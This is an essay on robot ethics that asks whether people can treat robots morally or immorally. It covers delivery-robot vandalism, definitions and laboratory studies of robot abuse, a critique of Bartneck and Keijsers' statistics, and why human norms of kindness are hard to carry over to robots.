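# Moral and Immoral Treatment of Robots, and Why Good Treatment Is Harder to Define

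## What it means to treat a robot morally or immorally

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people should design, use and treat robots. Much of it concerns harm that robots might do to people. A smaller literature concerns whether people can treat a robot immorally, rather than just carelessly, and whether they can treat it well.

Delivery robots provide everyday examples of both moral and immoral treatment. These small wheeled boxes carry restaurant orders along sidewalks, and roughly 5,000 operate in the United States, according to an analyst's estimate in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first*. In downtown Los Angeles, a passer-by named Jag Gonzalez found one lying face down, set it back on its wheels and went on to a movie. Three hours later, he saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner. Gonzalez tried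 to stop him, but the man crouched to look into the robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

Starship Technologies (2024), a delivery robot company, surveyed 1,632 students at 35 university campuses where it operates, and 43.3% said they had treated a robot as they would a person, for instance by saying "thank you" or "excuse me". The company was asking about its own product, so the figure is a poor guide to the general public, but thanking a robot is clearly not rare.

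Kicking the robot is wrong by several standards. It damages someone's property, which is a crime, and it may delay a customer's dinner and coarsen the man who does it. It also hurts the robot if the robot can suffer, but we can conclude that the kick was wrong without settling that question. The student who thanks the robot has surely done nothing wrong, but it is much harder to say whether the student has done something good, and by what standard. Thanking the robot doesn't make dinner arrive sooner, and the norm that makes thanks good between people depends on the hearer being able to take it as thanks.

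"Robot" has a fairly settled meaning, though many researchers are reluctant to define it. The philosopher David DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, uses the word for a programmable machine that interacts with its environment through sensors and can act at least somewhat independently of its programmers. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, say the usual definition also requires a body and actuators, the parts a machine uses to act on its surroundings. By that definition, a Roomba vacuum cleaner is a robot but a chatbot in a browser window is not. Most of the moral argument concerns social robots, which engineers design to interact with people in interpersonal ways, such as Paro, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch, and humanoid machines like Pepper. A delivery robot is a borderline case. It carries goods, but the operator Serve Robotics gives its machines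 round white eyes and human names, partly with vandalism in mind.

### Agents, patients and duties

A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly, and so can deserve praise or blame. A moral patient is a being whose treatment can be right or wrong for its own sake. An ordinary adult is both, while a baby is a patient only. In the Los Angeles scene the kicker was an agent, and the open question is whether the thing he kicked was a patient. (Whether robots can themselves be moral agents is a separate dispute. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, as Nyholm et al. report, thinks that they can be agents but not patients.)

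Moral status is the standing that a moral patient has. DeGrazia begins with an analysis on which X has moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations regarding their treatment of X, and have them for X's sake. The second condition excludes things like paintings. People have obligations regarding paintings, but not for the paintings' sake. A painting needs freedom from vandalism to stay beautiful only in the way that a car needs oil, since it has no point of view from which things could go well or badly. DeGrazia then tightens the analysis by requiring that X have interests and that the obligations respond to those interests. The tighter version already relies on a theory of what grounds moral status (his candidate is sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences), so the looser one is a better starting definition.

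An agent owes a direct duty to the robot itself. An indirect duty also concerns the robot, but the agent owes it to someone else or has it because of someone else's good. The philosopher Vincent Müller accepts only indirect duties concerning robots. On his view, as Nyholm et al. describe it, a person who mistreats a social robot may wrong its owner but can no more wrong the robot than a pencil or a toaster. Kant made a similar argument about animals. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, quotes his example of a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. In Kant's view, the man breaches no duty to the dog, but he damages humane qualities in himself that he ought to exercise toward other people. Some writers apply the same argument to robots.

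Immoral treatment of a robot therefore need not wrong the robot. The term covers any conduct toward a robot that breaks a moral prohibition, whatever the reason for the prohibition, so the Los Angeles kick qualifies even if the robot was only a motorized box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* also cautions against inferring a being's moral status from how wrong an act toward it is. For example, smashing a robot that carries someone's insulin is worse than smashing one that carries sushi, even though the two robots have the same moral status.

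### Three questions about a robot's standing

Whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether people should treat it as one, and whether people perceive it as one are three separate questions. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, but arguments about robots often shift between them.

Whether a robot can be a moral patient depends on the basis of moral status, which many philosophers take to be a capacity such as sentience. Nyholm et al. found most authors skeptical that current robots have any such capacity. The debate is now livelier over chatbots. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, and ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) discussed the suggestion. In November Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, repeated that current AI systems have no subjective experiences and cannot suffer, whereas Claude's maker,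 Anthropic, treats the question as open. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) covers this dispute. Later that month Sandle (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?*, discussed both the philosopher Thomas Nagel's dismissal of conscious chatbots and Anthropic's new safeguards against abusive treatment of its models. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both the flat denial that AI is conscious and the confident claim that it probably already is.

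There is no scientific consensus that any current robot has feelings. The people who take machine consciousness most seriously are mostly talking about language models, and their arguments give little reason to think that a robotic seal or a food delivery robot is conscious. The debate about language models would also apply to a robot that ran on one.

Whether people should treat a robot as a moral patient is a question about conduct, and the answer can be yes even if the robot is not one. Kant's argument has this form, as does a proposal by the philosopher John Danaher, which Nyholm et al. compare to an ethical Turing test. Danaher's rule is meant for cases where people cannot tell what goes on inside a robot. It says they should give the robot moral consideration if it consistently behaves like a being with moral status. Kant's reasons for kindness instead concern its effects on other people.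 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such reasons do not give a being moral status, even if they are good reasons to be kind to it.

Law also does not settle whether robots matter for their own sake. Mamak points out that legislators can in principle grant rights to whatever they like, and that ships have had formal legal status because there was a need for it. A statute on robot rights would therefore show only that a legislature found such rights useful.

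In psychology, perceived moral patiency is the degree to which people see something as able to benefit or suffer from what others do to it, whether or not it can. In the video behind Fox 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia*, the woman filming called the collision "so sad" and told the robot "Keep going my friend!" as it moved away on a damaged wheel. She may have been half joking. Nyholm et al. describe funerals in Japan for Sony's robot dog AIBO, held when the company could no longer update the older models, and the people who held them were presumably not joking, or not entirely.

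Perceptions of this sort can matter a great deal. Mamak cites an experiment in which people who attributed feelings to a robot became less willing to sacrifice it to save a group of humans. He finds this alarming because failing to save a person can be a crime. But these perceptions are not evidence that the robot feels anything, and they can even contradict the perceiver's own beliefs. Nyholm et al. note that people see social robots as in some sense alive while knowing that they are not.

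Some philosophers would object to separating the three questions. On the relational view of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, a robot's moral status depends on how people relate to it, not on its internal properties, so the mourning of AIBO's owners would bear directly on AIBO's moral status. This view may be right, but it makes a claim about how perception and moral status are connected, and that claim would be trivial if the two were the same thing.

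### Four classes of conduct

An act is wrong if it is morally forbidden, and required if not doing it would be wrong. All other acts are optional. Some optional acts are merely permissible, meaning there is no moral reason for or against them. Others are good, but nobody could fairly complain if a person didn't do them. Philosophers call these supererogatory, or good beyond duty.

Most of what people do around robots is merely permissible. An office worker who steps around a robot without looking up from a phone, for example, has treated it neither well nor badly. Researchers tend to study deliberate encounters, but *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) reports that people on the street most often interact with a robot only fleetingly or virtually ignore it. Responses also vary with the setting. In the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?*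 (2026), fast-walking pedestrians in a central business district nearly collided with delivery robots and seldom engaged with them, while many people in another neighborhood of the same city showed curiosity or empathy.

Setting a toppled robot upright can fall into different moral classes depending on what the person did beforehand and why they do it, even if the robot undergoes the same thing each time. In March 2026 people in Philadelphia kicked a delivery robot until it fell over, and then, according to Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE*, put it back on its wheels. Because they had knocked it over, they plausibly had a duty to right it, at least to the operator. Gonzalez righted a robot in Los Angeles that he had not knocked over, which was good beyond duty if it was good at all. Someone who rights a robot only because it blocks the way to the bus has probably done something merely permissible.

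It is sometimes unclear whether an act toward a robot is wrong or permissible. Avride, which makes the Philadelphia robots, says that people in a new area often step in front of one to see how it will react. According to the company, the robot usually stops and waits, and the people usually move on within a minute or so. It would be harsh to call this wrong. Blocking the robot for twenty minutes while someone's dinner goes cold would be harder to excuse, but there is no obvious point in between at which the behavior becomes wrong.

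In ordinary speech, "moral treatment" can refer to any of the three classes other than wrong. It may mean that someone did nothing wrong to a robot, did what they had to do, or did something admirable. On the weakest of these readings, good treatment would be very easy to define as avoiding whatever is prohibited. But then a sleeping person would be treating every robot morally, simply because they weren't harming any. Refraining from wrong is required, but it is not much of an achievement. In the stricter and more useful sense, moral treatment is conduct toward a robot that is morally good, not merely free of wrong, and a complete list of immoral acts would not be enough to identify such conduct.

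### Three ways a standard can be hard to specify

A specification, as used here, is a description of conduct exact enough that different judges sort the same acts the same way. Evaluation is separate, and refers to how strongly people praise or blame an act once someone has described it. The psychologist Lindsay Ouellette asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, and The Business Times reports that one in five would consider aggression for US$100. Kicking a delivery robot for US$100 is a very exact description, but people who accept it could still disagree about whether the act is vile or only shabby.

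Standards can be hard to specify because they are vague. Many people would agree that we should "be considerate toward robots" but disagree about whether that means saying "excuse me", waiting for the robot to pass or holding a door. DeGrazia writes that sentient robots would be entitled to considerate treatment. His first example is a prohibition, a presumption against making them suffer, and his next is looking after the basic needs of robots that depend on us. It is easier to define "considerate" by what it rules out.

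Precise wording does not settle disagreements about how people should treat robots. "Thank the robot when it hands over your order" is a clear rule, and an observer could check who follows it. But some people will think it good manners, while others will think it silly or, worse, a confusion that people shouldn't encourage. Philosophers disagree in a similar way. Janina Loh, in the account of Nyholm et al., regards the tendency to treat a robot as a friend or even a romantic partner as a capability worth celebrating, while Müller thinks views of this kind are deeply misguided. People also disagree about bad treatment. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a delivery robot onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". That may have been a joke, but some vandals probably do see themselves as protesters and would deny that they treated the robot immorally,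 even though they know what they did.

The rule "Do not cause a robot pain for fun" is reasonably clear, and hardly anyone would reject it. The remaining difficulty is that nobody knows which acts, if any, break it. DeGrazia explains why this problem is worse for robots than for lobsters. Researchers can look for nervous structures like our own in an animal and ask how pain would have helped its ancestors, but a robot has no neuroanatomy (unless its makers build in living neural tissue) and no evolutionary history.

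Among the tests designed for machines, DeGrazia considers one by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner especially promising. The examiner interviews the machine about ideas that seem to require first-hand experience of consciousness to understand, such as an afterlife without a body, or whether one person might see red where another sees green. Infants and animals would fail such a test, so a failure proves little, and a delivery robot that cannot hold a conversation could not take it. A pass has also become harder to interpret, because AI systems learn from human writing and can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any, an objection raised in Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*. Schneider's remedy is to restrict what the machine has learned before the interview, which would be difficult for a system trained on a large share of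 everything people have written. Even a convincing pass would establish only that the machine is conscious, and on DeGrazia's account an examiner would still have to find out whether any of its experiences were pleasant or unpleasant.

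## How immoral treatment of robots is defined and measured

Researchers who study hostile conduct toward robots usually call it robot abuse. Because it is not settled whether robots feel pain, their definitions describe what the person does and mostly leave open what the robot experiences. These definitions work well for kicking a robot but much less well for switching one off.

### The parts of a definition

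The roboticist Dražen Brščić and colleagues worked on helping Robovie, a humanoid robot, escape from children who abused it. The encyclopedia article *Violence against robots* quotes their definition of abuse, which covers physical violence and "persistent offensive action" that goes against the robot's role or its human-like nature. The abuse can consist of words, gestures or blows. "Persistent" seems to apply only to the offensive action, so a single blow could count as abuse but a single insult would not. The definition doesn't mention intention, although persistent offensive action is unlikely to be accidental.

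A person can break two norms when dealing with a robot. Blocking a delivery robot for twenty minutes breaks the norm against interfering with its job, whatever the robot looks like. Calling a reception robot an idiot doesn't stop it from doing its job, so if that is abuse, it is because the robot resembles a human in some way and people shouldn't talk to humans like that.

*What is robot abuse?* (Rezzani, Menéndez-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) defines robot abuse as actions by users against robots that resemble people's aggression against each other. Psychologists usually define aggression as behavior meant to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm, and a robot may not want anything. Requiring only resemblance avoids this problem, but then we need to know which features of the human act have to be present. An engineer who shoves a robot to test it makes much the same movement as a bully.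 If the movement is enough, the engineer has abused the robot, but if the bully's hostility is also required, the definition depends on intention again.

The same researchers had 69 university students imagine cases of abuse, since few people have much experience of robots. The stories fell into four patterns, named outburst, clash, oppression and rebellion. An outburst is a reaction to something an annoying tool did, whereas oppression of a faithful tool needs no provocation. In the clashes and rebellions, the students imagined the robot as a quarrelsome or unfriendly companion. Any of the four could leave a smashed casing, so we couldn't identify the kind of abuse from the damage alone. Real abuse may also differ from what students imagine in a workshop.

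Other researchers include intention in the definition. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017) counted as aggressive any "verbal or physical behavior that is meant to damage, insult, or belittle another". This rules out accidents, but the word "another" is awkward when applied to a robot. Someone who thinks of a robot as an appliance can mean to damage it but can hardly mean to belittle it, so whether "stupid machine" is an insult depends partly on what the speaker believes about the machine.

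It is also hard to infer a person's intention from the damage they do to a robot. In 2015 someone in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that traveled by hitchhiking. *Robot vandalism a senseless act* (2026), which discusses hitchBOT and a K5 security robot in San Francisco, argues that some robot vandalism is political rather than senseless and belongs to wider struggles over public space. A protester who smashes a security robot may be angry at the company or policy behind it, and attack the robot only because it is within reach.

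The hardest part of the definition is identifying which norm the treatment breaks. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) argues that the obvious candidate, a norm against damaging property, doesn't distinguish robots from cars or bicycles and can't explain why people are disturbed when owners abuse their own robots. Onlookers' distress is only a weak reason not to kick a robot, because almost anything will upset some people, including doing the right thing.

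Robot abuse and immoral treatment of robots overlap but are not the same. Someone who calmly steals sushi from a delivery robot breaks a moral prohibition without being aggressive. A protester might in principle have a good enough reason to break a surveillance robot. So even when an act clearly fits a definition of robot abuse, it takes a separate argument to show that the act is wrong.

### Laboratory stand-ins for abuse

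Robot abuse is difficult to study in a laboratory. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, explain that ethics boards may object, sophisticated robots are expensive to break, and people who know they are in an experiment want to make a good impression. Experimenters have mostly had to use substitutes.

One measure of immoral treatment was how strong an electric shock people would give a robot. Bartneck and Hu, in *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, imitated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants thought they were shocking a human learner for making mistakes. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports that every participant in the robot version went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's experiment. The participants also felt sorry for the robot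 and were visibly uncomfortable. This suggests that people have fewer scruples about shocking a robot, but participants in both experiments were following instructions, and those in the robot version could reasonably doubt that a shock would do any harm.

In another experiment, all participants followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. Bartneck and Keijsers think this may have measured obedience rather than abuse. The robots were also cheap and simple, so the result may not apply to a humanoid robot that talks.

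Milder substitutes include cutting a robot's power supply, using abusive language, and withholding points or money from it in a game. Experimenters can also do some of these things to people, which makes a comparison possible, but an imperfect one. A participant who leaves out "please" when talking to a robot may only want to seem rational. An act mild enough to try on a human volunteer can be so mild that it barely counts as abuse when done to a robot.

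One way around this is to have participants watch someone else mistreat a robot. In *This robot stinks!*, groups of about five people worked on a task with either a robot or a computer that recorded their answers. In half of the groups, an actor posing as a participant insulted the machine, for instance by calling the robot stupid, but nobody touched it. The other participants then gave their opinions in a survey. This procedure measures what bystanders think of an insult, not how readily people insult robots.

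Outside the laboratory, some people abuse robots and other artificial agents without being asked to. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites studies in which verbal abuse made up from 10% to over 40% of what people said to artificial agents. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports a field study in which several people stole from a small humanoid robot called Nao or touched it aggressively, while nobody did this to the humans in the study. The robot asked its abusers to stop, with mixed results. The request may reward people who find a protesting robot funny. The study can't show which of the many differences between a robot and a human led people to abuse only the robot.

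### The same blow to a human and a robot

To test whether people judge abuse of a robot more leniently than abuse of a human, researchers would ideally change only the victim. Bartneck and Keijsers came close to this with a 2019 video by the special-effects company Corridor Digital, in which men tormented what appeared to be Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. An actor had performed the movements of the computer-generated robot, so the same footage existed in two versions, one with a human victim and one with a robot.

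The researchers cut each version into 16 clips. In the first 14, people abuse the victim, with acts ranging from insults ("You are completely useless!") to kicks and gunfire. In the last two, the victim fights back. Each participant saw either the human or the robot version and rated every clip for violence, abusiveness, intention to harm and moral acceptability. The acceptability scale had seven points: forbidden, unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for and required.

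This design separates the act from viewers' judgment of it unusually well, because the clip shows exactly what the person did and the scale measures how strongly viewers condemn it.

The researchers recruited 166 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. That left 59 who saw the human and 68 who saw the robot. On average, participants rated the acceptability of abusing the human at 2.40 and the robot at 2.53, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot to be as immoral as abusing a human.

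The paper finds no statistically significant difference and concludes that there isn't one, which doesn't follow. A p-value of 0.275 means that if people judged both victims alike, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in more than a quarter of such experiments. It isn't evidence that people do judge them alike, because a small sample can easily miss a real gap. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly −0.1 to 0.36 scale points, where a positive number means more leniency when the victim is a robot.

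To show equality, researchers have to decide beforehand what size of gap would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Bartneck and Keijsers set no such limit. Their data support treating the two averages as practically equal if the smallest gap that matters is half a scale point, but not if it is a quarter of a point.

Several features of the study could also have hidden a difference between the ratings for the human and the robot. With the excluded participants restored, the averages were 2.41 for the human and 2.61 for the robot, and the p-value fell to 0.076. The excluded people were less inclined to attribute minds and feelings to things like fish or the environment, so removing them probably made the sample more sympathetic to robots. Of the 34 people who found the footage unrealistic, 23 had seen the human version. Some of the participants who remained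 may also have suspected that they were watching an actor, and so judged the bullies less harshly. Since no participant saw both victims, the two groups may also have used different standards for what was unacceptable, one based on how people should treat a robot and the other on how they should treat a man.

Viewers in the study still clearly disapproved of the abuse, whichever victim they saw. I expect this to surprise anyone who thinks that people see nothing wrong in kicking a machine. The researchers also looked for signs that viewers grouped the abuse into types, such as verbal abuse and taunting, and found none.

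Viewers found it less acceptable for the robot victim to fight back than for the human victim. They gave the human's retaliation an average of 3.74, close to "discretionary", and the robot's 2.99, or "frowned upon" (p = 0.003). They also saw the robot's response as more abusive, although the movements were identical, and this perception statistically accounted for the whole difference in acceptability. Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people may grant robots protection from harm without granting them a right of self-defense. They also suggest that people expect robots to be more rational than humans, or find a violent robot frightening. The results don't establish which explanation is correct.

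The researchers take the result as a sign that viewers condemned the earlier abuse because the robot seemed human, not because they thought abuse was wrong whoever suffers it. This inference seems too hasty to me, because the targets of the retaliation are human in both versions. Viewers could condemn a robot for attacking humans for reasons unrelated to their objection to the bullying.

### Three robots and one group of viewers

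Viewers' reactions may also depend on what the robot looks like. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the second, people kick and shove a two-legged robot, and in the third, they do the same to a humanoid made by Unitree. Average self-reported anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Software that analyzed viewers' faces through their webcams detected the most anger in those who saw the two-legged robot, which viewers also found the eeriest. Guilt was clearly higher for the two-legged robot than for the spider. It was also higher for the humanoid than for the spider, but that difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance, although the paper's text describes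 both differences as significant.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how human each robot seemed, but the people in the videos also behave differently. According to the team's later paper, the people who kick the two more humanlike robots are laughing, while the person with the spider works through its legs systematically, which some viewers took for a test. We can't tell how much of the extra anger came from the robots' shape and how much from the laughter. Bartneck and Keijsers avoided this problem by using the same movements for both victims.

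*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evidently draws on the same sample as the 2025 paper. Both report 201 participants with an average age of 43.60, the same numbers of men and women, the same ratings of how human each robot seemed, and the same overall average for anger. The 2026 paper cites the 2025 one as previous research that its findings agree with, but agreement between two analyses of the same people is not a replication.

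The 2026 paper adds a questionnaire on moral outlook, which separates people who put most weight on care and fairness from those who give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The effect of the robot's shape on anger did not differ significantly between these groups. The researchers' claim that moral outlook shapes how people reason about abuse rests mainly on written answers. In those answers, viewers who condemned the same video often gave different reasons. Some thought it wasteful to break working equipment, some compared it to cruelty to an animal, and others objected to what it revealed about the people doing it. Many who saw the spider lose its legs found nothing to condemn.

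### Why a prohibition carries over easily

A person who knows almost nothing about a robot can still see that someone is kicking it, because the kick, its force and the jeering are all part of the kicker's behavior. Corridor Digital's footage comes close to demonstrating this. The company replaced the victim but left the bullies unchanged, and viewers still recognized the abuse.

A rule against kicking is also easy to obey without learning anything about the recipient. It requires the same behavior toward a man, a dog or a robot, whereas anyone who wants to help has to find out what would help. People can also accept the rule for different reasons, as Yang and colleagues' viewers did, without having to agree on whether the robot matters for its own sake.

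Seeing a robot harmed may make it look more like a victim. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, tested the idea that people understand a moral act as something an agent does to a patient, and tend to fill in whichever of the two is missing. They found that people attributed more mind to artificial entities when the entities were harmed intentionally. A kick could therefore look wrong partly because it leads people to see the robot as a moral patient. This would help explain why a prohibition on harm feels natural when people apply it to robots.

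Some prohibitions on how we treat humans don't carry over to robots as easily. Bartneck and Keijsers describe a study in which children met the robot Robovie before an experimenter shut it in a closet despite its protests. Slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it away or eventually crushing it. But fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it, and the vast majority thought it should not get wages or a vote. Owning and selling a human being is one of the worst things a person can do, but to know whether owning a robot is wrong, we would need to know a good deal about the robot that we couldn't learn by watching its owner.

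### Tests, repairs and the off switch

In February 2015 Boston Dynamics published a video in which employees kicked Spot, its four-legged robot, to show that it could regain its balance. Many viewers considered the kicks abusive. Viewers reacted similarly when an employee used a hockey stick to knock a box out of the grip of Atlas, another of its robots. The company has since added a disclaimer that such treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot".

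Whether the kick to Spot counts as mistreatment depends on the definition. It was not aggression by the standard of *This robot stinks!*, because it was not meant to damage, insult or belittle anything. It also didn't violate Spot's role if a prototype's role includes being tested, though someone could still say that it violated the robot's animal-like nature. The kick certainly looks like aggression. Corridor Digital's video parodied these tests and copied them in its early scenes, so some of the conduct that Bartneck and Keijsers' participants rated as abuse was modeled on real engineering tests.

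Testers may enjoy mistreating a robot too much even when the test has a good purpose, but their laughter is ambiguous evidence of this. In 2007 the website DVICE released a video of staff hitting a Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, smashing it against a table and strangling it to see how it would respond. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* accepts that the tests had a sensible purpose but treats the staff's laughter as a sign that they lacked empathy. That may be right, but most participants in the hammer experiment also giggled or laughed, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the laughter could have released pressure, as in Milgram's experiments.

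Repair is an easier case, but it shows how much our judgment of an act depends on intention and context. A technician who takes the legs off a spider robot to replace its motors removes the same parts as the person in Yang and colleagues' video, but does so carefully, with the owner's permission, so that the robot can walk again. Nobody would call this abuse, just as nobody calls surgery assault when the patient has agreed to it. The comparison with surgery is imperfect, because the permission comes from the owner and not from the robot. This makes no difference if the robot is only equipment. If it were a moral patient, we would want to know whether the repair was good for the robot or only for its owner. We could not learn this from a definition of abuse based on whether the act violates the robot's role, since under that definition beating a robot built for people to beat up would never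 count as abuse.

Horstmann and colleagues studied a nonviolent act, switching a robot off. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty and personal with some participants and businesslike with others. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. With about half of the participants, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

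Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on and 30 switched it off anyway. Only 1 of the 42 who heard no objection left it on. Those who switched it off took an average of 10.0 seconds to try if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't. They hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected (14.4 seconds, against 6.2 for a chatty one), perhaps because a sudden plea didn't fit their impression of it.

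The 30 people who switched the robot off weren't hostile, and they had permission. If they treated it immorally, it was by overriding what sounded like a refusal, and how serious that would be depends on what switching a robot off is comparable to. Horstmann and colleagues note that the only human equivalents that come to mind are killing someone and putting them to sleep. Sleep is the closer comparison for a Nao that starts up again unchanged, but these participants had just heard the robot say it was afraid of not waking up. They also didn't know that an experimenter in another room was controlling the robot and that the fear it expressed was scripted.

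We also cannot assume the 13 people who left the robot on thought switching it off would be wrong. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or that it didn't want to be switched off. Others who left a robot on were curious whether it would keep talking or were afraid of operating it incorrectly, and one wrote, "I had the choice".

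## Why human standards of good conduct are hard to apply to robots

People don't grow up with settled manners toward robots, so those who want to treat one well usually start from a human-human standard, a norm for how people ought to treat one another. This can go badly wrong. For example, switching off the Nao robot that begged to stay on could fall under the norms for killing someone or for putting them to sleep.

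A robot's humanlike appearance can make human standards of good conduct seem easier to apply than they are. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* (Heinisch, Kirchhoff et al., 2024) cites research suggesting that people apply the norms of human interaction to robots that look more humanlike than mechanical. Elenoide, one of the robots in the paper's experiment, has silicone skin and a wig of human hair. These features might well prompt a customer to say "excuse me" to it, but they give it no more need for sleep than a delivery robot has.

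### Borrowing a norm step by step

It is safer to start from the reason for a norm than from the robot's appearance. We take a human norm, name the need it serves in people and ask whether the robot has that need. If it does, we keep the norm. If the robot has a different but related need, we replace the norm with one that meets it. If it has neither, we drop the norm, at least as something to do for the robot's sake. (There may be other reasons to follow it, such as the effect on bystanders.)

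The word "need" is ambiguous when applied to robots. A robot needs power at least in the sense that a car needs oil. Whether power is also good for the robot itself depends on what, if anything, makes a robot's existence go well, and theories of well-being differ about that. The steps below use "need" in the first sense, so a norm that passes them may benefit only the robot's owner.

The norm against hitting is the easiest to apply to robots. It protects people from pain and injury. A delivery robot may feel nothing, but a kick can still crack its casing or knock a sensor out of line, so it needs protection from much the same conduct. Since the aim is now to prevent damage, a slap too light to damage anything no longer breaks the norm, while leaving the robot out in rain it can't withstand does. But someone who applied "don't hit" to robots unchanged would rarely go wrong.

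The norm against insults protects people from humiliation and from fear of what might happen next. There is no sign that a delivery robot needs this protection, so we don't need the norm for the robot's sake. A robot that learns from what people say to it is a partial exception, because abuse would give it bad examples. But a norm based on its need for good examples would also rule out teaching it polite nonsense.

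Thanking people shows them that someone noticed their effort, and people who are never thanked tend to feel used. A delivery robot doesn't need recognition, as far as anyone knows, though its software may need a signal that the handover is over. The customer can give that signal by shutting the lid. Thanking a human courier also signals that the handover is over, but it would be odd to call shutting the lid gratitude.

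The human standard of regular days off is hard to apply to robots. Robots do have to stop when their batteries run down or their motors overheat, but a few hours at a charger or a few minutes of cooling meets those needs. A day without tasks gives a delivery robot nothing that a full charge wouldn't, unless it can get tired of making deliveries.

It is hard to tell whether giving a robot choices is a way of treating it well. People need choices partly because they have preferences that others can't guess, and partly because running their own lives matters to them. If an operator lets a robot choose between two routes, its software will pick whichever scores better on criteria that engineers set. That looks a little like a preference, but offering the robot more routes would not show whether it is one in the sense that makes choice valuable to people.

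Keeping robots company is also hard to call kind, because company relieves loneliness and nobody has shown that robots get lonely. A social robot like Paro needs company to do what its makers built it for, but that doesn't make keeping it company kind, just as using a hammer for its purpose isn't kind to the hammer.

The positive norms that remain mostly concern maintenance, such as charging and cooling, while questions about preferences and loneliness are still open. Borrowing human norms, however carefully it is done, can also only test norms people already have for each other. If a robot did have interests, some might concern being copied, paused or moved into a new body, and no human custom covers these.

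### What a robot's reply is worth

People also guess wrongly about what other people need, but they can usually correct themselves by asking and watching. For example, a host who assumes a guest wants company all evening can see the guest yawning and realize that the assumption may be wrong.

A reply is evidence to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. In terms of odds:

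odds after the reply = odds before the reply × (chance of this reply if the treatment helped ÷ chance of this reply if it did not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a day off helped an employee. Of employees who benefited, 90% would say so, and 30% of those who didn't would say the same out of politeness. If the employee says the day off helped, the probability that it did rises to 75%. But suppose a robot plays the line "Thank you, I needed that!" after every idle day. It plays the line whether or not the day helped, so hearing it shouldn't change the manager's estimate of whether the robot benefited.

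In an experiment by Heinisch and colleagues, 146 participants in a mock hardware store asked a robot for advice on a drill, discussed opening a customer account and asked for mold remover. A hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a script written by the researchers. The robot was honest and friendly to some participants. To others it was rude, and it recommended a noisier, less safe and more expensive drill because that suited the store owner. A participant who concluded that the rude robot disliked them would have been wrong, and asking the robot would not have corrected the mistake, because its answers were scripted too.

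People also have reason to distrust a robot's replies outside the laboratory, because whoever writes them may gain from how people respond. For example, a company that sells robot accessories could have its robots ask for them.

Some designed replies are still good evidence. A robot's low-battery warning depends on a sensor, so it usually means that the battery is low, but it is not evidence of whether the robot minds. Robots that run on language models have no line-by-line script, but they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. If one says that it would love a vacation, the reply is some evidence that it wants one, but we can't give it as much weight as the same words from a tired colleague.

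Humans follow scripts too. A cashier who says "Have a nice day" may only be following company policy, but we can look for signs that they mean it by watching their face or talking to them after work, when the policy no longer applies. These checks are less useful with a robot, because the designers who wrote its lines also designed its face and its behavior off duty.

### Why kindness is loose even between people

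A person who knows exactly what a friend needs or likes still has to decide when, how and how much to help. Philosophers call this freedom latitude and have long thought that some duties leave more of it than others.

Kant distinguished perfect from imperfect duties. In a footnote quoted in *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (Galvin, 2025), he describes a perfect duty as "one which allows no exception in the interest of inclination", so wanting to do something else is no excuse for breaking it. Helping others is an imperfect duty. Kant argues for it by imagining someone who adopts a policy of never helping anybody. That person could not consistently will that everyone do the same, because sooner or later they will need help themselves. The argument rules out never helping, but as Galvin notes, it leaves open which policy to adopt instead, and there are many between never helping and always helping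 as much as possible.

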